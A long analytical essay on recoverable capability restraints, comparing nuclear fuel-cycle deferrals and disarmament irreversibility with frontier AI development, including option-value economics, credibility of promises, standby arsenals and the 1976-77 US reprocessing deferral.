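# Reversible Restraint in Dual-Use Technology: Nuclear Fuel-Cycle Decisions and Frontier AI

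## What is a recoverable restraint?

In 1977 the United States deferred commercial reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium and uranium from used nuclear fuel. In December 2026 the Department of Energy was drafting agreements with three states for sites that may one day reprocess used fuel, according to *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks* (Patel, 2026).

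Reprocessing spent nuclear fuel is a dual-use technology, which means it serves both peaceful and dangerous ends. Governments, and lately AI companies, sometimes decide not to build, run, spread or extend such a capability even though they have it or could have it. That decision is a capability restraint. It is recoverable if the government or company could restore the capability with a known and bearable amount of time and money.

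The words "known" and "bearable" matter most in that definition. A government can leave itself free to resume and still discover, when it tries, that nobody in the country can build the plant any more or say what it would cost. A firm restraint can last for decades and stay recoverable, provided somebody pays to maintain the ability to resume.

### The two technologies

Most power reactors run on uranium, but only one form of it, uranium-235, splits readily enough to keep an ordinary reactor going. Uranium-235 makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium. Enrichment raises that share to a few per cent for most reactor fuel and to around ninety per cent for weapons. The same process produces both. In *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, a study for the Swiss government, Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011) point out that an enrichment plant built for civil fuel could switch to weapons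 material without much delay.

While uranium fuel is in a reactor, part of it turns into plutonium, which stays mixed with intensely radioactive waste when the fuel comes out. Reprocessing separates the plutonium, which can then be blended with uranium to make mixed-oxide fuel (MOX) for reactors. Planners in the 1960s and 1970s were more interested in the breeder reactor, which makes more fissile material than it consumes by turning the common form of uranium into plutonium. They expected breeders to make a limited supply of uranium last much longer. An energy system based on breeders needs reprocessing because the new plutonium cannot be used until it is separated from the old fuel.

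Separated plutonium worries governments because it can go into a weapon without enrichment. Used fuel is so dangerous to handle that the plutonium in it is hard to extract, and separation removes that protection. *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein, 2025) adopts the "spent fuel standard" of American disarmament experts, which treats plutonium as out of easy military reach once recovering it would be as hard as extracting it from used fuel. Reprocessing plants routinely separate plutonium from used fuel, and the separated plutonium no longer meets that standard.

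Frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems of the day, depends on different materials. A developer trains a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the data well. Anyone who has the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model. Training compute is the amount of calculation used in training, and it depends on how many specialised chips the developer has and how long they run. Developers usually then train the model further through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of current models' skill at programming and long, multi-step tasks comes from this stage.

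Release is a separate decision. A company can keep a finished model for its own staff, sell access through its own servers, or publish the weights for anyone to download. It can shut down its servers at any time, but nobody can recall published weights once other people have copied them to their own machines. The model's skills are themselves dual-use, because an attacker could exploit the same vulnerability that the model finds for a program's owner to fix.

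### From deferral to dismantlement

People use several names for restraints, and they use them loosely. A deferral postpones a technology without setting a date for its return. It need not interrupt existing operations, since a country can defer a plant it has never opened.

A moratorium is a declared halt to an activity that the declaring party already knows how to carry out. When Cliff and colleagues wrote in 2011, four of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty had publicly declared moratoria on producing fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction) for weapons. China was commonly believed to have stopped as well but had not declared a moratorium. This difference matters because a government that has made no declaration can resume production without having to retract one.

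A freeze stops a programme where it is, leaving the plants intact and usually monitored. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the world's nuclear inspectorate, monitored the freeze, which held for almost a decade. When the deal collapsed at the end of 2002, North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and expelled its inspectors within weeks, and by February 2003 American officials had confirmed that North Korea's reactor was running again.

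The speed of that restart led negotiators to the idea of disablement. Christopher Hill, the chief American negotiator in the later talks, described a sealed reactor as only politically disabled, because North Korea could restart it by breaking an agreement, expelling inspectors and cutting the seals. He also wanted enough physical damage to make a restart take about a year. The parties agreed on eleven steps at the reactor, the reprocessing plant and the fuel factory, such as removing furnaces and cutting steam lines. North Korea had completed eight when it walked out of the talks in April 2009.

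Dismantlement goes further than disablement by physically destroying or removing what the capability needs. The line between the two is blurred, since Cliff and colleagues note that some acts of disablement make a facility harder to repair than to replace. Conversion, which puts a military plant to civil use, is milder than either because the building, machines and operators all remain.

### The layers of a capability

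None of these names specifies how long it would take to restore a capability. A capability has several components, and each takes a different amount of time to restore. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) draws on sociologists of technology to divide these components into materials, competencies, institutions and "meanings", roughly whether people still regard the technology as legitimate to have. For fuel plants and AI, a more practical division is legal permission, plants, materials, skilled people, and the suppliers and finance behind them.

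Permission can return fastest, sometimes with one signature, but several bodies may have to grant it. Oklahoma's planned site would include fuel recycling, but Congress would have to pass legislation before the project could take shape, according to KGOU's *Oklahoma among 3 states chosen for nuclear lifecycle campus* (2026). Plants take years to build. Materials are available immediately if someone has kept a stock, but otherwise may take longer to restore than anything else. Suppliers and lenders are harder to predict because they decide based on their own prospects, and a firm that has lost money on a cancelled project may want more than a change in the law before it tries again.

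The layer of skilled people decays even if nobody dismantles it. Some of their knowledge is tacit, learned by doing and impossible to write down fully. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, whom Ritchie and Cliff et al. both cite, gave the example of machinists who make weapon components. If a generation of them died without training successors, later workers would have to reinvent part of the craft, even with the manuals. Libya shows how a lack of skilled people can hold back a weapons programme. Its government was willing to pay for a bomb, but it had so little expertise at home that it turned to the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and it still did not get far.

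How the layers combine matters as much as how long each one takes to rebuild. If a state can rebuild them at the same time, the slowest layer determines the total time. If one has to wait for another, as lenders may wait for a law and builders for the lenders, the times add up. A layer that looks vital may also not matter in a particular country. Closing the facilities that make fissile material or pits, the metal cores of warheads, does little to restrain a state that already has a large stock of what they make. Any estimate of recoverability therefore has to start from an inventory of what a particular owner still holds.

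### How irreversibility comes in degrees

The most useful measuring stick comes from people who wanted the opposite of recoverability. Cliff and colleagues set out to say what "irreversible" nuclear disarmament could mean, and soon gave up the dictionary sense, since a state with the will and the resources can always rearm. They borrowed a thought from the law professor Cass Sunstein, who had argued about environmental harm that the real issue is the cost of reversing it. Irreversibility then becomes a scale, running from what a government could undo by a simple decision to what would take a huge national effort. They marked five levels on it, each including everything before it:

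1. The state dismantles its warheads and stops producing fissile material for weapons.
2. It destroys the pits.
3. It destroys its stocks of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and opens all its nuclear facilities to monitoring.
4. It eliminates its enrichment and reprocessing plants, civil ones included.
5. It eliminates every nuclear facility, reactors and all.

The levels differ greatly in how long they take to reverse. A state that has only taken its warheads off their missiles could put them back in hours or days, while Cliff and colleagues guess that a small, imaginary state at the fifth level would need a decade or more. The first three levels leave intact the kind of civil fuel-cycle plant that the United States deferred in 1977, so a country could dismantle every warhead, destroy every pit and burn every stock, and still own the machinery for making more plutonium.

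The scale ranks mainly by fissile material, which is reasonable because this is the hardest part of a weapon to get, but it largely leaves out laboratories, suppliers and skills. Ritchie addresses these omissions by treating a nuclear weapons complex as a large social and technical system that survives only because people keep funding it, training recruits, refurbishing warheads and persuading politicians. On this view, disarmament becomes firm when the links between materials, skills, institutions and beliefs have broken and the parts themselves have begun to decay, which we can call structural disarmament. As long as the parts are merely dormant, people can reconnect them, and more easily than the first time, because they have fitted together before. Ritchie admits that this is partly speculation, since no established nuclear power has ever disarmed.

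If he is right that a capability lasts only through constant work, a government that stops the work moves along the scale without deciding to. After thirty years of neglect, a deferral, nominally the mildest restraint, could be harder to undo than a disablement whose removed parts are stored in a warehouse.

Mayhew and colleagues, at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), tried to add times to the scale. Bernstein, a physicist who had spent his career at American weapons laboratories, broke disarmament into nine steps. The three authors rated how much each step adds to irreversibility and, where they could, estimated how long it would take to undo.

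| Step | Effect on irreversibility | Estimated time to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Remove warheads from missiles and aircraft, disable the delivery systems | Limited | No figure; technically easy |
| Monitor stored warheads and pits | Limited | No figure; easy, but inspectors would notice |
| Destroy the pits | Moderate | Months to a year with a working pit factory, otherwise years |
| Stop producing pits | Moderate | Months or years for roughly 10 to 100 pits |
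| Destroy or disable the pit factories | Significant | Several years |
| Put fissile material into a form unfit for weapons | Significant | At least two to five years |
| Destroy or disable military enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and plutonium reactors | Significant | About five years, less with a large civil industry |
| Stop funding weapons design laboratories | Significant | No figure |
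| Destroy all enrichment and reprocessing plants, civil ones included | Significant | Five to ten years or longer for a few dozen weapons |

These times are similar to what negotiators call breakout time, the time between a decision to break a restraint and possession of the forbidden capability. They are expert judgements rather than measurements, and they depend on defining rearmament as ten or more weapons, a definition Mayhew and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. They also depend on an assumed level of effort. Mayhew and colleagues note that the Manhattan Project went from almost nothing to the first bombs in about four years, which is faster than several of the table's estimates for states with far more knowledge to draw on. Part of the difference is that the table's estimates are for a larger arsenal. The rest is presumably that few governments would spend as heavily as the United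 States did in wartime, although a threatened one might.

The most telling entry is the one for military fuel plants, where the five-year estimate shrinks if the state has a substantial civil nuclear industry. Because the technology is dual-use, maintaining the civil industry shortens the time needed to return to military use, whether or not anyone intends it to.

Two terms describe this situation. Latency means being able to build a weapon but not having built one. In May 2025, Mayhew and colleagues cited Iran as a state that had had the technical ability for many years without building a weapon. Latency can be a by-product of a nuclear power industry. Hedging means deliberately keeping the ability to reverse the restraint, as insurance against cheating or surprise. The United States hedged when it took warheads out of service under its 2002 treaty with Russia and held many of them in reserve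 instead of destroying them. The American physicist Siegfried Hecker, who visited North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex in February 2008, judged that North Korea was hedging too, because it was storing all the equipment it had removed. Inspectors can confirm that such equipment is in storage, but it is much harder to establish why its owner has kept it.

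## What does keeping the way back open gain, and what does it cost?

Storing removed equipment, as North Korea did, costs money and makes other governments suspicious. An owner may accept both so that it can decide later, when it knows more. In the 1970s, economists writing about wilderness worked out how to value the freedom to decide later. Strategists had been arguing since 1946 over the harder question of whether being able to rearm makes a disarmament agreement stronger or weaker.

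### The value of deciding later

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wild land that a developer wants to build on. Nobody can restore the wilderness after building, but an owner who leaves it alone this year can still build next year. Planners don't know how much people will come to value the wilderness, and waiting brings information that they can use only if they have not yet built. A planner who just picks the option with the better average outcome overlooks this benefit. Arrow and Fisher showed that it gives preservation extra value, even for a planner who does not mind risk. Claude Henry, a French economist, independently reached a similar result the same year.

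In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD calls the benefit of delaying a decision "quasi-option value". It says this benefit exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more before taking it. Without that chance, the decision would be just as uncertain later.

In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a closely related idea for firms, which they called option value. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) later examined how the two ideas relate. A firm that builds a plant spends money it cannot get back and gives up the chance to wait for better news, so it should build only if it expects the plant to earn more than its cost. Dixit and Pindyck also considered a shipowner in a slump, who can keep an oil tanker sailing, lay it up and pay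 for maintenance, or scrap it. Laying up the tanker closely resembles a recoverable restraint. Paying for maintenance makes sense if the slump is likely to end before the bills exceed the cost of replacing the ship.

In the wilderness case, only building is irreversible. But a government deciding about a dangerous technology can make a lasting mistake either way, because deploying it may do permanent harm and an abandoned industry may never come back.

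### A worked example

Suppose a technology is worth 100 if it is safe and −200 if it is not, and the probability that it is safe is 0.6. Deploying it today is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −20, and abandoning it is worth 0. Now suppose the owner will learn in a year whether it is safe, values next year's gains at 0.9 of this year's, and must spend 10 to keep the capability ready. The owner can then deploy the technology if it is safe and otherwise abandon it, losing only the 10 spent on upkeep. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 100 − 10, or 44.

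The owner could instead save the 10, let the capability decay, and rebuild it at some cost R if the technology proves safe. That plan is worth 0.54 × (100 − R), so upkeep is the better choice only if R is more than about 18.5. The threshold is well above 10 because the owner pays for upkeep whatever happens, but pays for rebuilding a year later and only if the technology proves safe.

A deferral has no end date, though, and the owner may have to pay for upkeep many times. The same numbers look quite different if the answer takes longer to arrive:

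| Years until the answer arrives | Value of waiting with upkeep | Upkeep beats rebuilding only if R is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 18.5 |
| 2 | 29.6 | 39.1 |
| 3 | 16.6 | 62.0 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 87.4 |
| 5 | −5.5 | No value of R is high enough |

In the last row, upkeep is a worse choice than giving up, because an owner who faced a rebuilding cost above 100 would not rebuild at all. The figures apply only to this example, but anyone who defends a long deferral as cheap insurance should estimate when the answer will come.

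The example also assumes that the answer is correct. If the owner's test is right only 80 per cent of the time, whether the technology is safe or dangerous, waiting one year is worth 18.8 instead of 44. If the test is right less than about 65 per cent of the time, the owner would do better to abandon the technology than to pay the upkeep.

Information may not arrive by itself either. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Hanemann (1985) pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had assumed "independent learning", meaning that the facts arrive whether or not anyone develops the land. But people often learn about a technology by building and running it, in which case a complete halt may teach them very little. In the example, a trial at one tenth of the scale would lose 2 on average, a small loss for a clear answer, provided that a small trial does only a small share of the harm. In *Information and the concept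 of option value*, Hanemann (1989) found that some of the standard results need changing when an owner can develop part of the land rather than all or none of it.

### Why other parties may not believe it

Governments often restrain themselves in the hope that others will do the same. Keeping the freedom to reverse that decision makes it harder to persuade others, who are more likely to follow if they expect the restraint to last.

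The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can gain by removing its own options, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it to show the enemy that it cannot retreat. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott formalized a related problem, time inconsistency, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce but is no longer the best one to carry out after other people have acted on it. In one of their examples, the government doesn't want people to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for dams. People build anyway, because they know the government will want to protect the houses once they are built.

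A promise to defer a technology can fail in the same way. A government makes the promise to get other countries to hold back, but once they do, the reduced competition may make resuming more attractive. If the other countries foresee this, they will not hold back.

James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways for a government to make its promises more believable. It can sink costs, by spending something up front that it can't recover, or tie its hands, by arranging to suffer if it breaks its word, for instance by making the promise loudly before its own voters. Demolishing a working plant does some of both, since the owner loses the plant at once and would have to pay for a new one to resume. A costly signal persuades only if an owner who meant to cheat would have been unwilling to send it, and the same applies to a pause in AI training. Upkeep is also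 a visible expense, but it tends to signal that the owner wants to be able to resume.

The worked example can take this in. Let T be the gain from resuming early, before the answer arrives. An owner who bore all of the possible harm would feel no temptation, since deploying at once is worth −20. But suppose that it would suffer only a quarter of the damage, which makes immediate deployment worth 60 − 20 = 40 to it. Suppose also that a rival will take half the prize if it waits, which cuts the value of waiting from 44 to 17. T is then 23. The owner holds back only if

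cost of reversal + expected penalty ≥ T.

If the capability has decayed and would cost 18.5 to rebuild, a penalty of 4.5 is enough to deter reversal. If the owner has kept everything ready, reversal costs it nothing and the penalty has to be the full 23. At a rebuilding cost of 18.5, upkeep and decay are equally good for the owner's budget, but with upkeep, anyone relying on the owner's promise needs a much larger penalty to back it.

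A penalty that works never has to be carried out, so a larger one need not cause greater losses. But someone must be willing to impose it when the time comes, and a promise to punish can be as time-inconsistent as a promise to refrain. If the owner thinks the chance of punishment is one in three, the penalty must be 69 to deter as much as a certain penalty of 23.

For nuclear weapons, one chance in three might be optimistic. In *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (2008), Perkovich and Acton pointed out that early detection has a drawback, because a state that inspectors catch before it has finished a bomb can deny that it meant to build one. It can blame a paperwork error or claim that it only wanted to frighten a neighbour into changing its behaviour. Governments would then disagree about whether a breakout was under way and how urgent it was, and some would care more about their other dealings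 with the accused state. If the United Nations Security Council were responsible for enforcement, any of its five permanent members could veto action against itself or a friend.

Schelling (2005), *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay that first appeared in 1960, recalls that ancient rulers who hated and distrusted one another exchanged hostages to enforce their bargains. A hostage provides a penalty for breaking the bargain without a court or a committee, and leaves the giver's capabilities intact. A modern equivalent might be money or fuel that a state deposits with the other side and forfeits if it resumes the restrained activity. This only works if both sides can agree on what counts as resuming.

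This model is greatly simplified. It treats the owner as a single mind, although a government contains ministries, laboratories and opposition parties that want different things. It holds T constant, although a war scare could multiply it overnight. It assumes that outsiders know what reversal would cost. It also leaves out how the other side can respond, which is the central issue in the dispute about irreversible disarmament.

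### When both sides can rebuild

A state gains most from breaking an agreement if it will be the only one with the forbidden weapon. If its rivals can rebuild quickly, it gains less, and T falls. So a state that keeps an easy way back weakens its own promise but gives its rivals a reason to keep theirs.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which advisers to the American government wrote in 1946, based its plan on this idea. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the dangerous plants and stockpiles everywhere. These would still be on some country's soil, and the Authority could not defend them against that country's army. The plants that mattered were then all in the United States, so leaving them there would have given other nations little to rely on except American good intentions. The report therefore proposed spreading plants among the leading countries,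 under siting principles meant to keep a "strategic balance". If one country seized the plants on its territory, others could seize theirs and would be no worse off.

The scheme also dealt with part of the enforcement problem, because nobody could pass off the seizure of an international plant as a paperwork error. Perkovich and Acton think its main insight is that the less nuclear work states are allowed to do on their own, the less room there is to argue over whether one of them has cheated. But the balance might not have held, because in 1946 most of the people who had designed and built bombs were in the United States, with a few in Britain. A government that seized a plant without such people would still have been well behind. A revised version of the plan, the Baruch Plan, failed at the United Nations, so nobody has tested the scheme.

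The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn made a more general version of the argument in 1960. He thought a country could sign arms-control agreements more safely if it had factories and staff ready to expand production, because it could respond quickly to violations. In *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, Ford (2010) traces the idea from Kahn to the journalist Jonathan Schell, who applied it to complete nuclear disarmament.

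Schell's *The Abolition* (1984) began from the fact that nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build a bomb. Earlier plans for abolition had seemed to need a world government to guard against cheating, and states showed no interest in founding one. Schell proposed using this knowledge to deter cheating, an approach he called weaponless deterrence. States would abolish their weapons but keep fissile material, trained workers and production plants at an agreed level of readiness, perhaps weeks from new bombs. Any state that broke the agreement and rearmed would soon face other nuclear powers again, so "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation."

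McFarlane (1984), in a review of *The Abolition*, complained on behalf of the peace movement that Schell had kept deterrence, which the movement wanted to escape. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books found no guidance on how to reach the agreement Schell proposed and reduced his message to "agree to agree". The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that Schell's mechanism would not work at all, because only finished weapons deter. He worried that an aggressor could seize territory while its victim was still rebuilding its weapons, and then dare the victim to start a nuclear war to get it back.

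Waltz probably goes too far if he means that the capacity to build a bomb has no effect on anyone. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, the American secretary of state flew to Tokyo to reassure Japan, which has the technical means to build a bomb but has not built one. Ford reads this as a country benefiting from weapons it does not have. But the example shows influence over an ally, and deterring an enemy in a crisis is harder. Ford later judged, in *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents* (2024), that countries on the brink of weapons appear to gain at least some deterrent power, and that the concept is slippery.

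Schell's plan has a practical difficulty that Waltz's objection does not address. Inspectors would have to visit the standby plants to make sure that nobody was making bombs there, and Perkovich and Acton observe that these visits would reveal where the plants are. Schell wanted states to disperse their production in an emergency, but an enemy with good conventional missiles could destroy the plants first. Another difficulty, as *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?* points out, is that a state has to know what kind of arsenal it would want to rebuild, and how large, before it can decide which machines and specialists to keep.

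### Did the hedge make reductions possible?

Christopher Ford, a former American nonproliferation official, makes a blunt case for keeping a way back in *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* (2024). People built the bomb from nothing once, he argues, so they could do it again, and more easily now that everyone knows it works. He therefore thinks it is dishonest to demand irreversibility. He also doubts that irreversibility would be good even if it were possible, because a state might one day face a threat to its survival that it could counter only with nuclear weapons.

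After the Cold War, the United States took some warheads out of service but kept them in reserve. Ford argues that without this reserve, it would have cut its deployed forces much more slowly and might have stopped much sooner.

Planning documents from three administrations, covering both parties, give Ford some support. In its 1994 review, the Clinton administration called its policy "lead and hedge", meaning that it would lead the world in reductions while keeping enough stored warheads to reverse course. The Bush administration wanted to rely less on stored warheads and more on factories that could respond to new threats. The Obama administration wrote in 2010 that restoring the factories would allow it to keep fewer spare warheads. Officials therefore connected the reductions to the ability to undo them, but this doesn't show that the reductions would have stalled otherwise. The Soviet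 Union had collapsed, and the case for smaller forces was strong without any hedge. Ford is also not a neutral source, since he defended the policy for the Bush administration in 2007.

Ford has less evidence for his claim about deterrence. The United States let its weapons factories shrink so far that it cannot now produce significant numbers of additional warheads, and he fears that this encourages Russia and China to build up. He may be right, but both countries have other reasons for wanting larger arsenals, and he offers no evidence to distinguish this motive from the others.

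Ford's examples also may not apply to complete disarmament. The American reserve consisted of finished warheads, and the country still had many more on its missiles and submarines. Kahn had explained that a violation is tolerable if it is small compared with the forces that remain. Ten hidden bombs would change little between two states with a thousand each, but could be decisive between two states that had otherwise disarmed. A hedge that helps a country go from ten thousand weapons to two thousand may therefore not help it go from ten to zero. Ford seems to accept this. He cites Schell to show that even some supporters of disarmament have found a use for reversibility, but adds that he thinks Schell's scheme is probably unworkable.

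Perkovich and Acton, writing about those last few weapons, expect nuclear-armed states to insist on some ability to rebuild, at least for a transitional period, whatever the strategic merits. Their reasons are mostly about domestic politics. In a democracy, an opposition party could easily frighten voters if the government were giving up its last bomb with no way to rebuild, so a government that foresaw this would make the ability to rebuild one of its conditions. Weapons laboratories would lobby for the same thing. Once one state insisted, the others would insist too or refuse to finish disarming.

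This forecast has very little historical evidence behind it. South Africa is the only country to have eliminated a nuclear arsenal it built itself, and it did so in secret. Perkovich and Acton reasonably take the secrecy as a sign of how hard an open debate would be, but we cannot infer from one government's wish to avoid a debate what the debate would have produced. Their forecast is still more plausible than the opposite one, that several rival powers would simultaneously give up both the weapons and every means of making them.

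They suggest treating standby arsenals as a further step in arms reduction, acceptable for a limited time, but do not conclude that the hedge is a good thing. In the meantime, they want governments to work out together what ability to rebuild each could tolerate in the others. Current American research focuses mainly on what the United States itself would need.

### A race to rearm

The most serious objection to all these schemes came from Schelling (2009), who asked in *A world without nuclear weapons?* what it means to "have" the bomb. He had once suggested that Switzerland does not really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. By the same reasoning, a country's nuclear status is a timetable of how many weapons it could produce by what date, and disarmament can change that timetable but not eliminate it. He added that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in his freezer,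 and that a responsible government would assume others had hidden some.

He then imagined a major war, or the approach of one. Each government expects its enemies to rebuild their nuclear weapons, so it starts rebuilding its own. The first to finish has a few bombs and a brief monopoly. It can use them on the other side's plants while building more, threaten to use them unless the other side lets in saboteurs to wreck its programme, or strike the enemy's leaders and demand surrender. All of these would count as self-defence. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis, any war could become a nuclear war," he wrote. He preferred to leave the existing powers with smaller arsenals and the relative quiet they had reached.

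Schelling argues that a rival's ability to rebuild can either lower or raise T in the worked example. In peacetime it lowers T, because a cheater can expect the rival to respond. In a crisis it raises T, because the rival may already be rebuilding and being second could be fatal. Critics of standby arsenals compare such a crisis to 1914, when Germany's war plan required it to attack before Russia had finished mobilising.

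Two defenders of standby arsenals have tried to answer this objection. Michael Mazarr thought it very unlikely that states would plan to fire their weapons as soon as they had reassembled them. Ford replies that nobody can be sure what a losing side would do with a temporary monopoly, whatever its earlier doctrine. Bruce Blair argued that the first weapons to come back would steady the rest of the race. As Ford points out, this amounts to admitting that ready weapons are more stabilising than absent ones, which is at odds with Blair's case for removing them.

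A better answer might be that few of the countries already able to build nuclear weapons appear to have hair-trigger plans for doing so. Ford cites estimates from the 1990s that perhaps forty countries had the technical ability. This is only weakly reassuring, because many of them are protected by an ally's nuclear weapons and none has lived through a great-power war in a disarmed world. But it suggests that the nervousness depends on how hostile the countries are, and Schelling's scenario starts from a war or something close to it. He also said more than once that he had not seen anyone work the scenarios through, so his conclusion is a very good strategist's warning rather than a finding.

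Schelling asked whether making disarmament harder to reverse would help, and left the question open. Suppose one state can always rebuild in a fifth less time than its rival. If the rival needs ten weeks, the faster state has the bomb to itself for two weeks, but if the rival needs five years, the monopoly lasts a year. Deeper disarmament lengthens this dangerous interval, although it also gives everyone else years to notice and intervene by other means. Which effect is larger depends on whether anyone would intervene, which is again the question of who imposes the penalty.

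### The case for irreversibility

The more careful defenders of the word "irreversibility" use it in a way that avoids Ford's complaint. Ritchie, in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, adopts a distinction between "total" irreversibility, which nobody can achieve, and "adequate" irreversibility, which means making rearmament harder. He compares the idea to what Immanuel Kant called a regulative ideal, a standard that people can approach but never reach. Ford himself agrees that it is worth asking how difficult, slow and expensive rearmament would be.

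Ritchie's distinction between a dormant weapons complex and one whose parts have decayed also applies to Schell's plan. A standby arsenal would deliberately keep the complex dormant and prevent its parts from decaying.

Harald Müller, a German scholar of arms control, explained why that worries people who want disarmament to last. Standby arsenals would keep alive the belief that nuclear war could come at any time. They would also preserve a class of "arsenal-keepers", institutions with an interest in preventing final abolition. The worked example leaves this out because it treats the upkeep of 10 as only a fee for readiness. In practice, the money pays people who have reasons to argue for going back and the expertise to be heard. Upkeep can therefore make reversal both less expensive and more politically tempting.

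Perkovich and Acton report that many countries without nuclear weapons see disarmament as a way to reduce the power of the United States, Russia and China to push others about. An arrangement that let those three rebuild their arsenals within weeks, while everyone else stayed years behind, would preserve much of that power and give these countries a further grievance. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty adopted the principle of irreversibility in 2000, as one of thirteen practical steps towards disarmament, and reaffirmed the steps in 2010.

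Perhaps the best reason for irreversibility is that governments change. A leader's promise binds a successor only so far, but a successor who inherits an empty site, no stockpile and no staff has to start again. Ford's own cases suggest that political change matters more than physical obstacles. South Africa gave up its bombs as apartheid was ending and the threat it feared had receded, and Argentina and Brazil ended their weapons programmes after both had moved from military rule to democracy. Ford takes this as a reason to mend relations between states before worrying about clever treaty terms. It also means that restraint depends on political conditions that may not last, and physical obstacles would be useful if those conditions changed. Ukraine shows the drawback of such obstacles. It gave up the Soviet weapons on its soil in return for assurances about its territory, and Ford accepts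 that it might be forgiven for feeling ambivalent about that decision now, although he doubts that it could have maintained or used the weapons.

Perkovich and Acton describe how a state could keep a hedge for a limited time. Much of the skill of making weapons passes only from worker to worker, so a state could stop hiring some years before it disarmed and keep just enough staff to look after the remaining weapons safely. It would retain an advantage in rebuilding, but this would fade as its specialists died, until building a bomb was about as hard for it as for any other country.

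## How did the United States defer plutonium reprocessing in 1976 and 1977?

The American reserve of warheads preserved a working capability, but no commercial reprocessing plant in the country was running when President Gerald Ford deferred civil reprocessing in October 1976. One plant had closed, another had never opened, and a third was nearing completion without a licence to operate.

### The plants before 1976

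In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) announced that it planned to stop offering civil reprocessing because it wanted private industry to take over, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing* (2008). A private company, Nuclear Fuel Services, opened a plant at West Valley, near Buffalo, New York, in 1966. Its operators chopped up fuel rods by remote control behind thick concrete, dissolved the pieces in nitric acid, and used a solvent to separate the uranium and plutonium from the waste and then from each other.

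West Valley reprocessed commercial fuel as well as government fuel. The Department of Energy's *WVDP Phase 1 Decommissioning Plan* (2022) reprints a list of every batch from the department's 1996 study of the plant, and the list includes fuel from Dresden, Yankee Rowe, Indian Point and other power stations. The Congressional Research Service cites the same study but mistakenly describes West Valley as a plant for weapons-programme fuel that never reprocessed commercial fuel. The N-Reactor, a government reactor at Hanford in Washington State, supplied about 60 per cent of the tonnage but only about 28 per cent of the plutonium. About two thirds of the plutonium came from power-station fuel, which spends years in the reactor and so builds up more plutonium per tonne. The Department of Energy's *Plutonium Acquisitions* also records that the government bought plutonium from the utilities, and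 that West Valley had separated most of it. The country therefore had some experience of reprocessing commercial fuel, but only six years of it.

The West Valley plant could in theory reprocess 300 tonnes a year, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Brief History of Reprocessing and Cleanup in West Valley, NY* puts its total output at 640 tonnes, little more than a third of its capacity over six years. Nuclear Fuel Services shut it in 1972 to make it larger and more reliable. The company evidently expected to reopen it, since it accepted another 750 fuel assemblies between 1973 and 1975. But it sent most of them back, and in 1976 it told New York State that it was leaving the business. The Congressional Research Service blames stricter regulation, while the Union of Concerned Scientists blames rising costs. Both may be right, because stricter rules would have made the rebuilding more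 expensive.

General Electric had already halted work on its plant at Morris, Illinois, in 1972. It had permission to build the plant but did not seek a licence to operate it, and used the site to store fuel. That left the large plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, which Allied-General Nuclear Services had been building since 1970. In 1976, Exxon applied to build another.

Barnwell also needed buyers for its plutonium. In 1974 the AEC began an environmental study of mixed-oxide fuel, known as GESMO, to help decide whether ordinary reactors could use recycled plutonium on a large scale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's licensing work, wanted to allow some commercial use before the study was complete. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. NRC* (1976) records that a federal appeals court refused to allow this in May 1976. A 1976 memorandum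 to Ford, in the collection of the State Department's Office of the Historian, described industry's plans as already stalled by doubts about economics, safeguards and regulation. Some of the planned reprocessing would probably not have happened anyway, so it is hard to say how much the deferral prevented.

### India's test and the plutonium trade

India, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 and described it as a tool for large construction projects. Rossin, a nuclear engineer who served in Ronald Reagan's Energy Department, recalls in *U.S. Policy on Spent Fuel Reprocessing* that the test made supplier countries rethink how a civil programme might lead to a bomb. He criticises the deferral but sets out the case for it fairly fully. France and Germany were then planning nuclear sales that would have brought enrichment or reprocessing plants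 to Pakistan, South Korea, Taiwan and Brazil, and the United States pressed them to reconsider.

Inspection seemed a poor answer to the problem. Every measurement has some error, and in a large reprocessing plant the errors could add up to many kilograms of plutonium a month. Over a year that would be enough for several bombs, so a government might divert plutonium without inspectors being sure that any was missing. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter also worried that a state could prepare every other part of a weapon in advance and take the plutonium last. Other governments would then have almost no response window, the time they have to act once they can detect a breakout.

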